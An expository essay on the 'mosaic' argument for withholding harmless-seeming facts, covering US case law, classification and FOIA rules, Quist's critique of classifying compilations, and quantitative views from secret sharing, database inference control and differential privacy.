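# Mosaic theory and compilation risk as grounds for withholding security information

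## What the mosaic argument claims

The mosaic argument is that whoever holds a fact that is harmless by itself may withhold it if someone could combine it with other facts to learn something damaging. American courts have accepted versions of the argument since the 1970s, mostly from intelligence agencies. Police forces and keepers of infrastructure data also make it, and AI developers face the same question when they decide how much to publish about their protections against misuse.

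Suppose a navy wants to keep a warship's sailing date secret. A leave calendar in the crew's canteen shows all shore leave ending on the same Sunday night. A wholesaler in the town has an order to deliver several weeks' food to the quay on Monday. The tug company has reserved two tugs for the warship's berth every morning that week, because the navy has not told it which morning they will be needed. The tide table, sold in shops by the harbour, shows only one morning that week with enough water for so deep a ship. Each document is unremarkable by itself, but a person who reads all four can work out the day of sailing and the approximate hour.

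Suppose a newspaper asks for the leave calendar. Under the mosaic argument, the navy may refuse even though the calendar does not mention sailing. The navy would not need this argument to withhold the sailing order, because the order is a direct hazard, meaning information that would help an attacker by itself.

Lawyers usually call the mosaic argument "mosaic theory", a phrase with two other uses that are not the subject here. One is a doctrine about the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, under which long surveillance can amount to a search even if no single observation would. The other is a method of valuing a company by piecing together public facts and minor private ones.

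### The five premises

The legal scholar David Pozen, in a passage that Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* quotes, puts the underlying idea generally: items "of limited or no utility to their possessor" can take on significance in combination. That is a claim about information, and hardly anyone would dispute it. It does not yet give anybody a reason to withhold anything. To get from there to a refusal takes five premises:

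1. The facts together reveal something that none of them reveals alone.
2. An adversary would collect the facts and combine them.
3. What the combination reveals would cause real damage.
4. Withholding this particular fact would prevent that damage or seriously delay it.
5. The harm avoided outweighs the loss from secrecy, and whoever decides can be trusted to judge it.

The argument needs all five premises, and the warship example is persuasive partly because it assumes the first. Whoever invents such a story picks papers that fit together. A real spy would have to pick out the leave calendar from all the other calendars, food orders and bookings in the port, and recognise which few papers belong together. Premise 2 assumes that an adversary can do this, which is reasonable for a hostile intelligence service with a permanent watch on the harbour but much less so for a lone saboteur.

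Premise 3 depends on circumstances that the papers do not contain. In wartime, the sailing date would be very useful to a submarine commander. It has no value if the same ship is leaving for a festival that the navy has already advertised.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it is about one fact rather than the whole collection. A spy who already has the tug booking and the tide table may be able to work out the day without the calendar. The premise therefore depends on the calendar's marginal contribution, which is how much it raises the adversary's chance of success given what the adversary already has. If that contribution is small, the case for secrecy is weak, however alarming the complete picture. Withholding the calendar can still serve its purpose if it only delays the spy until the ship is at sea.

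The last premise contains two claims. One is about how the harms compare, and the harm from secrecy varies greatly. A newspaper loses little without a leave calendar, but a record of how officials treated prisoners may be the only way for the public to learn of a crime. The other is about the person making the comparison, who usually works for the body whose conduct the record describes.

Defenders of the argument still have a serious point about that person. Unlike the newspaper, the naval officer knows about the tugs and the tide. If the officer publicly explains why the calendar matters, anyone listening learns which other papers to look for. So the people best placed to judge the danger may be unable to describe it, and everyone else has to take much of what they say on trust. This also makes it hard to tell a bad claim from a good one.

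### *Marchetti* and *Halkin*

Two appeals-court opinions of the 1970s gave the argument its standard wording. Neither arose from a request for government records.

Victor Marchetti worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1955 to 1969 and served as executive assistant to its deputy director. When he joined, he signed a promise not to divulge classified information without permission. After resigning, he published a novel about a fictional intelligence agency and an article critical of the CIA. In March 1972 he offered *Esquire* and six other publishers an account of his experiences. The government said the account contained classified information and sued to enforce the promise. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that Marchetti had to submit his writings to the CIA before publication. It also held that the agency could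 block only classified material that was not already public and should respond within thirty days.

The mosaic passage comes where the court explains that, if the CIA refuses permission, a judge may review only whether the information was classified and whether it had already become public. The court left the executive to decide whether the information deserved to be classified. It gave as a "practical reason" that the significance of one item often depends on knowing many others, so what looks trivial to an outsider may look momentous "to one who has a broad view of the scene". It added that judges could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to judge what should be classified.

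When the court wrote this, it had no particular combination of facts before it. It named no adversary and did not show how a harmless item could lead to a harmful conclusion. It stated premise 1 as a general truth and used it to settle who decides, the second half of premise 5. Elsewhere the opinion quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that a government might stop publication of "the sailing dates of transports". The mosaic passage extends that protection from the sailing date to the leave calendar by taking the decision away from the judge.

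Judge Craven, a member of the panel, was willing to presume that a classification was reasonable unless the challenger proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, but he rejected a flat rule that no court may ever review one. Protecting reasonable secrets, he wrote, does not require courts to protect "the frivolous and the absurd." Marchetti's later book gives his concern some support. The government first demanded 339 deletions, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, and the CIA cut the number to 168 after negotiating with Marchetti's lawyers. Some of the abandoned deletions may have been concessions rather than mistakes, but the CIA's willingness to drop about half of them under pressure shows that it did not need them all.

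The word "mosaic" comes from the other case. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, along with other agencies and three cable companies. They alleged that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants under two programmes. In MINARET, which ran from 1967 to 1973, the NSA searched foreign signals for names on watchlists, which over the years included about 1,200 Americans. In SHAMROCK, the cable companies handed over the telegrams entering and leaving the country, and the NSA processed them. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, a rule that lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security, and declined to say whether it had acquired any plaintiff's messages.

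The D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) explains how even a yes or no for each plaintiff could reveal intelligence methods. Suppose a foreign organisation has corresponded with several of the plaintiffs and knows which circuits carried which messages. If the NSA confirms that it acquired one plaintiff's messages and denies acquiring another's, the organisation can begin to work out which circuits the NSA monitors and by what methods. The court said more generally that intelligence work in the computer age is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger business, and that thousands of innocuous-looking pieces can show how an unseen whole operates. It quoted the *Marchetti* passage in support and upheld the privilege for both programmes.

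This is a far better example of the argument than *Marchetti*. The court described the inference and had in mind a believable adversary, a foreign government or organisation with its own record of the traffic. The reasoning looks weak at premise 4. Congressional investigators had already published a good deal about SHAMROCK, and in another lawsuit, *Jabara v. Kelley*, the government had admitted that the NSA acquired six of the plaintiff's communications. The trial judge in *Halkin*, who had heard the NSA's secret testimony, thought that after so much disclosure an answer about SHAMROCK telegrams would do no harm. The appeals court replied that the government may disclose in one case and refuse in the next. That is correct as law, but the court did not explain what the second disclosure would add to the first.

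Judge Bazelon, joined by Chief Judge Wright, wanted the full court to rehear the case. He had read the secret affidavits too, and he accused the panel of a "willing suspension of disbelief". He also objected that the panel had weighed nothing against the need for secrecy. The plaintiffs needed the withheld fact to prove that the government had violated their constitutional rights, so secrecy ended that part of the case and left the surveillance unexamined. This did not matter to the panel, which regarded the privilege as absolute once properly invoked. Judges who had read the same secret papers disagreed about them, which fits poorly with *Marchetti*'s view that such papers are beyond a judge's competence.

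### Classification levels and the Freedom of Information Act

Marchetti wanted to publish and the *Halkin* plaintiffs wanted to sue, but Just Security notes that the mosaic argument is most familiar as a reason to classify documents and refuse requests for them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that presidents write most of the classification rules by executive order. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out three levels. An official may mark information Confidential if one could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. At every level, the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official must leave the information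 unclassified, and nobody may classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. The reasonable expectation test combines premises 2, 3 and 4, so an official can satisfy it without writing down who would combine the facts or what the fact in question adds.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which stands in the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, pulls the other way. Any person may ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Three of them matter for mosaic claims, and the law-enforcement exemption, number 7, matters in three of its parts:

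- Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order, in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. That they could have classified it is not enough.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute shields, if that statute leaves the agency no discretion or lays down what it may withhold. The law on protecting intelligence sources and methods, which figured in *Marchetti*, is an example.
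- Exemption 7(A) covers law-enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings.
- Exemption 7(E) covers law-enforcement techniques and procedures. It also covers guidelines for investigations or prosecutions, if one could reasonably expect their release to help people get around the law.
- Exemption 7(F) covers law-enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger anyone's life or physical safety.

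Agencies use the mosaic argument to show that an innocuous-looking record falls under one of these exemptions, none of which mentions mosaics. The agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure.

A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge decides the matter afresh, and the agency bears the burden of justifying its refusal. This differs from the arrangement in *Marchetti*. Congress amended the act in 1974 to let judges decide whether officials had classified a record properly. Bazelon pointed out in *Halkin* that Congress did so over President Ford's objection that judges lacked the expertise.

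The agency makes its case mainly through a declaration, a sworn statement in which an official explains why it is withholding the record. The agency usually also submits an index that lists each withheld document or passage, the exemption claimed and the reason. Lawyers call this a Vaughn index, after the 1973 D.C. Circuit decision *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The judge may also read the records in private, or *in camera*. This is a good check on a claim that a record is dangerous by itself, since a judge can recognise a sailing order. It helps much less with a mosaic claim, because the leave calendar doesn't include the information about the tugs and the tide, so the judge has to rely on the declaration.

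Agencies must also segregate records, which means removing the exempt parts and releasing the rest. Department of Justice guidance cites a 1993 D.C. Circuit ruling that puts the burden on the agency to show that it cannot reasonably release more. Segregation assumes that the parts of a record can be judged separately, which the mosaic argument denies. Taken far enough, the argument would leave nothing to release, because any part that is harmless alone could be combined with other information to reveal something harmful.

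How closely a judge examines an agency's claim depends on deference, the practice of accepting the agency's judgment of harm if it is plausible and specific enough. In *Halkin*, the D.C. Circuit gave the state secrets claim "utmost deference" and said that an agency's affidavit gets "substantial weight" under FOIA, a somewhat weaker standard. The Department of Justice's guide to FOIA quotes a common test, under which the judge need not agree with the agency about the danger as long as the agency's view survives a check of its "reasonableness, good faith, specificity, and plausibility". Courts also accept that any forecast of harm is partly speculative, and they treat a demand for proof of actual harm as overstepping. A mosaic claim meets the plausibility requirement rather easily, since almost any fact could fit into some picture. Specificity is harder to show because the agency has to say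 which picture the fact fits into and roughly what it would add, and the agency will often reply that it cannot do so in public.

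## Can a collection of unclassified facts be classified?

In the warship example, the navy could try to keep the leave calendar itself secret, or it could keep secret only a folder that combines the calendar with the food order, the tug booking and the tide table, while letting anyone see each paper separately. The mosaic argument is mostly a reason to withhold the calendar, but American classification rules deal more directly with the folder. An official may classify the folder if the papers together reveal something damaging that none of them reveals alone. Specialists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether this makes sense, because a spy who can see all four papers can put together the same folder.

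Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Department of Energy's K-25 site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a detailed case against classifying collections of unclassified facts. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991) attributed some of the disagreement to people using the word "compilation" for several things that need different treatment.

### Four things people call a compilation

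A bare compilation is an orderly arrangement of existing facts to which the compiler has added nothing of substance. Quist's examples include a township map drawn from public land records and a table of road distances between a state's cities. A clerk could make either one. Both save readers work but contain no facts that weren't already in the sources.

Other compilations require expert judgment. The *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics* includes only measurements that its editors consider reliable, and a review article comments on other people's results. Both give readers a specialist's judgment that was in none of the sources. If that judgment is secret, or reveals a secret when combined with the facts, officials can classify the document under the same rules as any other document containing a secret.

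An association is a link between two facts that reveals something neither fact reveals alone. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a manual for officials who decide what to classify, mentions common circuits that control frequencies. Officials may not classify such circuits if they are unmodified commercial parts, but the fact that a particular weapon contains a particular circuit may reveal something secret about the weapon. One sentence is enough to state that fact, so an association does not require a large collection of information.

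In the remaining case, many records together reveal a total that no single record does. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the American nuclear weapons programme, warned its classifiers that one production or shipping record might show a quantity too small to matter, but enough of them would show how much material a programme was handling. Working out the total requires only addition. It is also hard to identify which record reveals the secret, since each contributes only a little.

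The warship folder is more than a bare compilation because someone who knew what to look for picked its four papers out of all those in the port, which would have filled a warehouse. That selection is most of what a spy would gain from the folder.

### The test in section 1.7(e)

The current test is in section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and that the individual items do not otherwise reveal.

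Those standards require an official, at every classification level, to be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The government must also own, produce or control the information, which must belong to one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence methods. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification standards*, the official need not describe the damage in writing when classifying the information but must be able to support the decision in writing.

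As of late 2026 the order appears to be unchanged. The Defense Department issued its manual under the order in January 2025, and the federal regulations implementing it were still in place in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the same two conditions from the order's predecessor, Executive Order 13292. Because the test is set by executive order, a president could rewrite it without Congress's approval. Lauren Harper argued in September 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, that Congress should set the classification rules itself.

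The test covers two of the mosaic argument's five premises fairly well. It requires an official to identify something that the facts reveal only together (premise 1) and describe the damage that would follow (premise 3). But the official does not have to show separately that keeping this compilation secret would stop an adversary from making another one (premise 4), a question that comes up only as part of the general forecast of damage.

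The test is also little help to an official who wants to withhold the leave calendar, because the test applies to the compilation and leaves the parts unclassified. Executive Order 12356 of 1982 came closer to the mosaic argument, because under it officials considered the damage from disclosing information "either by itself or in the context of other information". Some officials read the phrase as permission to classify compilations, while Quist thought it referred to associations. The standards in the current order do not include the phrase. An official can still argue that releasing the calendar would cause damage because of what else is public, but that argument has to meet the general standard and cannot rely on section 1.7(e).

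### Quist's case against classifying bare compilations

Quist proposed that a compilation should be unclassified if all its parts are unclassified, including their context, and the compiler has added nothing of substance. He based this mainly on the keystone principle, a Department of Energy rule that nobody may divide a secret so that all its parts are unclassified. If a secret photograph were cut into puzzle pieces and every piece were unclassified, anyone could collect them and put the photograph back together, so at least one important piece has to stay classified. By this reasoning, if assembling unclassified pieces reveals a secret, officials were wrong to leave at least one of them unclassified.

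Quist applied this to lists of research projects. The Defense Department had sometimes classified collections of unclassified project titles because together they revealed trends in secret research. He answered that if the trends need protection, officials should classify the titles that reveal them, since an adversary could otherwise collect the titles and work out the trends. The AEC had given similar advice about shipping records, telling its classifiers to give the higher classification to enough records that nobody could work out the revealing total from the rest.

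Quist accepted the mosaic argument. He told classifiers to assume that anyone who receives a fact is highly qualified in the field and knows every related unclassified fact, and he quoted the mosaic passages from *Marchetti* and *Halkin* in support. By his reasoning, the navy could withhold the leave calendar if it was the last fact someone needed to work out a secret. But he objected to keeping a folder secret when the navy would release each paper in it separately.

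The keystone principle describes what officials ought to do but cannot guarantee that they have done it. An official who releases a harmless fact may not foresee what someone else will publish ten years later. By the time anyone notices the mistake, the fact may already be in libraries. Quist's reasoning implies that the secret is then lost and that classifying the compilation achieves nothing. This is right if adversaries are diligent, but less clearly so if the pieces are obscure and nobody has yet thought of putting them together.

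His practical objection is easier to accept. An adversary who can get unclassified items can compile them without espionage, so classifying the compilation costs money and protects nothing. Seeing secrecy markings on plainly available information also makes people take the whole classification system less seriously.

Quist also made this objection on legal grounds. The 1982 order, like the current one, allowed officials to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and he argued that the government does not control papers it leaves unmarked and unlocked. The legal version of the objection is weaker, because any one of the three is enough. A list that government employees produced would qualify even if the government had lost control of every item on it.

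He also had an arithmetical argument. If releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, releasing an unclassified item does 0, by definition. Any number of zeros adds up to 0, so a compilation of unclassified items must be unclassified too. The argument works only if damage adds up item by item, and according to the mosaic argument it does not.

Quist himself noticed a different gap in the argument. Officials who weigh risks against benefits may find that the risks of several items add up while their benefits overlap. Suppose each of five reports carries a risk of 1 and a benefit of 3, but all five give the public the same benefit. Releasing any one report is worthwhile, but releasing all five carries a risk of 5 for a benefit of 3. So even without a mosaic, officials can have a reason to treat a collection differently from its parts.

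Quist found further support in copyright and trade secret law. Copyright protects a compilation only if the compiler used judgment in selecting or arranging the material, and it never covers the facts themselves. A combination of common workshop practices is a trade secret only if something about the combination is unique. Quist thought secrecy rules should likewise protect only compilations to which the compiler has added something.

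Copyright is a poor comparison because it doesn't depend on whether information is dangerous. A list of informers' addresses may show no originality and still get people killed. Trade secret law is a closer match, but it partly supports the opposing view. Quist quotes a court that held that a process can be a trade secret even though every component is public, if their unique combination gives its owner a competitive advantage.

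Quist then rejected an exception for compilations that take a great deal of work. The case for one rests on an analogy with scientific data, which officials sometimes classify even though an adversary could reproduce it, because reproducing it would use up the adversary's people and money. As a guide to how much effort counts as substantial, Quist cited a figure of fifteen person-years from the Manhattan Project. But he argued that the accepted practice covers work requiring scientific expertise, while a bare compilation requires only clerical labour. Most appeals courts at the time also refused to grant copyright for labour alone.

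This is the least convincing part of his case. Fifteen person-years of clerical work is a real saving for an intelligence service, and premise 4 allows for secrecy that only causes a serious delay. A better reason to distrust the exception is that clerical work keeps getting faster. The Department of Defense manual already has officials consider whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence". Software may now finish in an afternoon a compilation that would have taken a team of clerks a year in 1991, in which case keeping it secret would cause hardly any delay.

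### The Defense Department and the "added factor"

The Defense Department agreed with Quist about the ordinary case. Its 1982 regulation treated compilations of unclassified items as normally unclassified, but made an exception for "unusual circumstances" in which the combination provides "an added factor that warrants classification". One official gave the example of individually unclassified items that become classified when associated with one another. Quist replied that officials could already classify such associations and that they had nothing to do with compiling. A federal appeals court nevertheless accepted the added factor in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982).

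The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, had a similar rule with clearer examples. The added factor could be that the information was complete for its purpose, or that it represented an official evaluation. Quist cited this rule in support of his position, but the example of completeness fits that position poorly, because a clerk can make a complete list without any expert judgment. Readers of a list labeled "complete" learn that there is nothing more to find, which they could not learn from any single entry. Quist could call this contextual information, but if context includes whatever a list reveals by being a list, his rule would permit much of what the department wanted to do.

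Quist suspected that the department needed the added factor because of the way it marked documents. Its staff classified each paragraph separately, so they could easily miss what two paragraphs revealed together. Classifying the whole document as a compilation then corrected the mistake. The Department of Energy did not mark its nuclear weapons information by paragraph, partly because the classification of one paragraph can depend on the others. Quist admitted that this explanation was oversimplified, but the problem he described remains, because the current White House order still requires agencies to indicate which portions of a document are classified.

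The department's approach can leave more information public. To hide a research trend under the keystone principle, officials have to classify some of the project titles. If they classify only the full list, a scientist can still look up any single project. But this protection is weak, since a patient reader can look up every project.

The Coolidge Committee, which the Secretary of Defense had set up to investigate classification in the department, thought the protection was worthless. It reported in November 1956 and, according to Quist, gave the classification of compilations of unclassified data as an example of the department's "attempt to do the impossible", because the department was trying to hold back information that was already out of its hands. The chairman, C. A. Coolidge, was a former assistant secretary of defense, and the other members were four retired senior officers from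 the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. They had all spent their careers around military secrets, so their criticism can hardly have come from a general dislike of secrecy.

Classification by compilation was still in use in July 2008, when the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions telling Navy classifiers to consider it because of the "large volume of data" on the Navy's networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instructions, objected that the policy lends itself to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgment than ordinary classification. The Navy's reason was also weak by itself, because a large volume of data makes it more likely that someone could find a revealing combination but does not show that one exists.

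Under the Department of Defense manual of January 2025, officials should avoid classifying a compilation merely because it puts a significant amount of information in one place, unless they can explain the damage to national security. The combination must reveal something new. An original classification authority, a senior official with the power to classify information for the first time, makes the decision and must record it in a security classification guide, which other staff follow when they mark their own documents. The guide must state clearly which compilation is classified, at what level and for how long.

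The manual also lists questions to help officials decide what to classify. One is whether classification can protect the information effectively, and for how long. This is close to the objection that Quist and the Coolidge Committee raised. But it is only one question among many, and the paragraph on compilations does not require the individual items to be hard to collect.

Outsiders will struggle to check how officials use these rules. The department does not authorise the public release of its classification guides, even the unclassified ones, because one guide contains so much unclassified information that it may identify something critical. It may label such a guide controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive material that is not classified. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reports that the department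 has also proposed a law that would let the defense secretary withhold information in that category from people who request it. If Congress passed it, the department could refuse to release some compilations without meeting the test in section 1.7(e).

### The 500 missile silos

Quist took a puzzle from a 1982 article by E. Smith. Suppose the United States has 500 missile silos. The location of each silo is unclassified on its own, but the locations of all 500 together are classified. Is a list of 23 of the locations classified, or a list of 499?

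Since a list of one silo is unclassified and a list of 500 is classified, there must be some number at which adding one more silo changes the list's status. Suppose officials allow lists of up to 23. The twenty-fourth location is no more secret than the others, yet adding it makes the list classified. Someone could also get around the limit by splitting all 500 silos into 21 unclassified lists of 23 and one of 17. A higher limit would require even fewer lists. If only the complete list is classified, one person can publish 499 locations and another can publish the last one.

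The keystone principle gives a definite answer once someone decides how many locations are enough to cause harm. If harm begins at *k* locations, officials can leave at most *k* − 1 of them unclassified, so they must classify at least 501 − *k*:

| Locations needed to cause harm | Locations officials must classify |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 |
| 400 | 101 |
| 24 | 477 |

The first row looks absurd, because an attacker with 499 locations already has 99.8 per cent of the targets. The mistake is to assume that the first 499 do no harm. The last row comes close to making every location secret, which is hard to do with something as large as a missile silo. In all three rows, officials must choose particular silos and keep their locations out of every unclassified document, so they can no longer treat each location as unclassified by itself.

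Section 1.7(e) requires the official to identify a relationship that the list reveals, however many items it contains. A list of 23 silos scattered across several states might reveal nothing beyond their locations, whereas a list of 23 neighbouring silos might show how the air force spaces them and where to look for the next one. Whether a list of 499 silos can be classified also depends on what the secret is. For choosing targets, it is practically as good as the full list. If the secret is the size of the force, a list of 499 not marked as complete leaves the reader unsure whether there are 500 silos or 600. The puzzle has no single answer because it does not state what the classification is meant to protect.

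Real classification guides have had the same fault. Quist gave an example in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter revised from his earlier report of the same title. Under guides for communications security equipment and materials, individual inventory reports were unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list of the materials at a facility was classified. One reader might take that to mean 75 per cent of the materials and another 99 per cent. Most people who use a guide have no authority to make original classification decisions, and Quist pointed out that whoever picks the percentage is making one. A guide with an exact percentage would avoid that problem, but people could still split the list into parts that fall below it.

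### The 100 Confidential items

A second puzzle is whether a collection of classified items should have a higher classification than any single item in it. Normally a document takes the level of its most sensitive item, so a report containing only Confidential items is Confidential however long it is. Quist considered adding up the damage instead. Suppose that releasing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000. A document with 100 Confidential items could then do as much damage as one Secret item, so it should be Secret. By the same reasoning, a document with 100 Secret items should be Top Secret.

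The items must differ in substance. Quist gave the example of 100 Confidential codes that all open the same computer system. Releasing all of them would do little more damage than releasing one, because one is enough to get in. He was in effect counting each item's marginal contribution, allowing for items that repeat each other but not for items that become more dangerous in combination.

Quist thought the rule was sound in theory because each classification level is defined by an amount of damage, and many small harms can equal a large one. Putting a number on damage is difficult, but officials already estimate damage whenever they choose a level. The ratio of 100 to 1 is arbitrary and could just as well be 10 to 1, but he regarded that as an ordinary policy choice.

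The rule causes practical problems when someone reads more than one document. At the Department of Energy, an employee with an L clearance could see Confidential nuclear weapons information but needed a Q clearance to see Secret nuclear weapons information. Suppose one report contains 60 Confidential items and another contains 50 different ones. Each has fewer than 100 items, so each is Confidential, and an L-cleared employee who needs them for work may read both. The employee then knows 110 items, which together amount to Secret information under the rule. Quist asked what the security office should do then. It could request a Q clearance for the employee, or it could penalise someone for handing over Secret information, although everyone had followed the markings.

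Such cases would arise constantly, since anyone who worked with Confidential information long enough would pass 100 items. To apply the rule properly, the security office would need a record of every item each employee had ever read, with duplicates removed. In 1991 Quist recommended against adopting the rule. In a later chapter he was slightly milder, concluding that security-related difficulties "may preclude its general use".

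The Department of Defense manual allows officials to classify a combination at a higher level than its parts, but they have to show that it reveals something new, and counting the items is not enough. The executive order defines a compilation as a gathering of unclassified items only, so an official who raises the level of Confidential items presumably relies on the general definitions of Secret and Top Secret. Requiring officials to show something new avoids Quist's arithmetic, but it does not solve the problem of the two reports. If something new emerges only from reading both, the employee with the L clearance will still learn it, and each report will still be marked Confidential.

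## How to measure what one more fact adds

The damage a fact can do depends on what its reader already knows, so officials cannot settle the matter by giving each item a fixed number of units and adding them up. They can try to estimate the fact's marginal contribution instead. Let K stand for the facts an adversary already holds and x for the fact an official is thinking of releasing. The marginal contribution of x is

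P(success | K and x) − P(success | K)

The measure is the adversary's chance of success with the fact minus the chance without it. Premise 1 of the mosaic argument requires the chance to be much higher with all the facts than with any one of them alone. Premise 4 requires the difference to be large for the disputed fact.

### The warship in numbers

Suppose a submarine commander knows of 16 possible sailing times, all equally likely, and can lie in wait for only one of them. Each of the four papers rules out half of the remaining times, whatever order they are read in. Real papers would not divide the possibilities so evenly, but the pattern is easier to see this way.

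| Papers held | Times still possible | Chance of a correct guess | Added by the latest paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1/16 | |
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Any of the four papers could be released last, and whichever is last adds eight times as much as the first, so it looks the most dangerous. If only the leave calendar is still secret, an official can truthfully say that releasing it would turn an even chance into a certainty. If the calendar had been released first and the food order were the last paper left, the official could have said the same about the food order.

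The last fact matters more because nobody can take back the three papers already released. But if all four are still secret, withholding any one of them gives the navy the same protection, keeping the commander's chance at 1/2. The navy can therefore withhold whichever paper the public would miss least. Withholding two would keep the chance at 1/4.

A public fact is already in K, so withholding it achieves nothing. If sailors' families have posted the leave dates online, the calendar's marginal contribution is zero. The official often won't know whether a fact is public. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the commander can find the dates elsewhere, the expected benefit of withholding the calendar falls from 1/2 to 1/10.

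The estimate also depends on how much else the commander has found. Quist advises assuming that a reader knows every related unclassified fact, and on that assumption the calendar contributes 1/2. If the commander has an even chance of having found each of the other three papers, the average contribution is about 0.21. Quist's assumption makes sense against a large intelligence service, but in this example it more than doubles the calendar's estimated contribution for a less thorough reader.

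How much a fact adds also depends on how success is defined. With two submarines, the commander can cover both times that remain possible after three papers, so the fourth adds nothing. A commander who will risk a submarine only when certain of the time gets no benefit until the fourth paper. An agency that calls a fact the missing piece therefore has to know what the adversary is trying to do with it.

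### Two cards that reveal nothing separately

Each paper in the warship example gives the commander some help by itself, but a cryptographic technique called secret sharing can split a fact into pieces that give no help individually. Suppose the possible sailing times are numbered from 0 to 15 and the ship sails at time 11. The navy picks a random number in that range, say 7, and writes it on card A. It then adds 7 to 11, subtracts 16 because the total is above 15, and writes the result, 2, on card B.

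Card A shows a random number, 7, which is no use alone. Card B shows 2, and it is no use alone either, because each of the 16 sailing times would produce a 2 with exactly one choice of random number, and all the choices were equally likely. Someone with both cards can subtract 7 from 2 and add 16 to get the sailing time, 11. The chance of a correct guess is 1/16 with no cards or one card, and 1 with both.

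This shows that items can be harmful together even when each is harmless alone, so the risk of releasing a set can't be found by adding up the risks of releasing each item alone. Either card contributes nothing if it is released first and 15/16 if it is released second. The keystone principle still holds, since the navy can protect the date completely by keeping one card secret. But somebody has to review the cards as a pair. If two offices each reviewed one card without consulting the other, both would find their card harmless and release it, which would reveal the sailing time.

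Ordinary records can reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose one list gives salaries by employee number and another gives employee numbers by name. Neither list contains a named person's salary, but anyone with both can look it up.

### Aggregation and inference in secure databases

Database designers faced this problem when they built systems for people with different security clearances to share. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues surveyed their work in *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems* (1996), a report for the US government's National Computer Security Center. The inference problem is that users may deduce secret information from data they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem arises when a collection has a higher classification than any item in it. In both cases, information can leak without anyone breaching a security mechanism.

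The survey distinguished data association from cardinal aggregation. In data association, the secret is a link, such as the one between a government agency and its contractor. In cardinal aggregation, the number of items matters, as with the missile silos. Designers could control data association fairly well by storing the link separately and giving it a higher classification, but researchers were still looking for effective ways to enforce a rule about quantity.

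As with the silos, a user can get round a limit by asking for the items in batches. Even a system that records what each user has seen cannot stop two users from pooling that information. One technique in the survey was to classify some of the data at a higher level from the start, which is much the same as the keystone principle.

Researchers also classified the channels through which users might infer a secret. Some require a strict logical proof, and others require a proof that works if the user assumes a few extra facts. A probabilistic channel exists when the likelihood of a forbidden inference is above an acceptable limit. This type fits most mosaic claims best, but someone has to choose the limit.

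Many of these researchers considered only inferences from information inside the database, which made the problem manageable. But as Ashby and colleagues pointed out, real adversaries also use specialist knowledge and common sense. They can also learn from a record's disappearance, which may show that someone has just raised its classification. A database can log what its users have read there, but not everything else they know.

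### Reconstruction and the privacy budget

Statistical agencies have a similar difficulty because they publish totals but promise to protect individual answers. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal each answer yes or no to a question, and an agency publishes three totals: one yes between Ann and Bob, one between Bob and Cal, and two among all three. No single total reveals anybody's answer. But Ann and Bob gave only one of the two yeses, so Cal must have said yes. Bob and Cal gave only one yes between them, so Bob said no and Ann said yes.

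Adding errors to the totals protects individuals only if the errors are large enough. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how large they have to be. They treated a database as n ones and zeros, one for each person, and each query as a request for the total over some group. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of n, an attacker who asks enough queries can reconstruct almost the whole database in a reasonable amount of computing time. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of two or three would give practically no protection against someone with enough totals.

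Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, say that a rigorous definition of privacy must state what counts as a failure, how powerful the adversary is and what outside information the adversary has. That outside information is K, and nobody can list it. Differential privacy avoids the need for a list by limiting how much a release can reveal about any one person, whatever the adversary already knows.

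The agency adds random noise to its results so that changing one person's record can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.1 times. If an attacker knows everyone else's answers and thinks Ann is equally likely to have said yes or no, seeing the result can then make the attacker at most 52.5 per cent sure of her answer.

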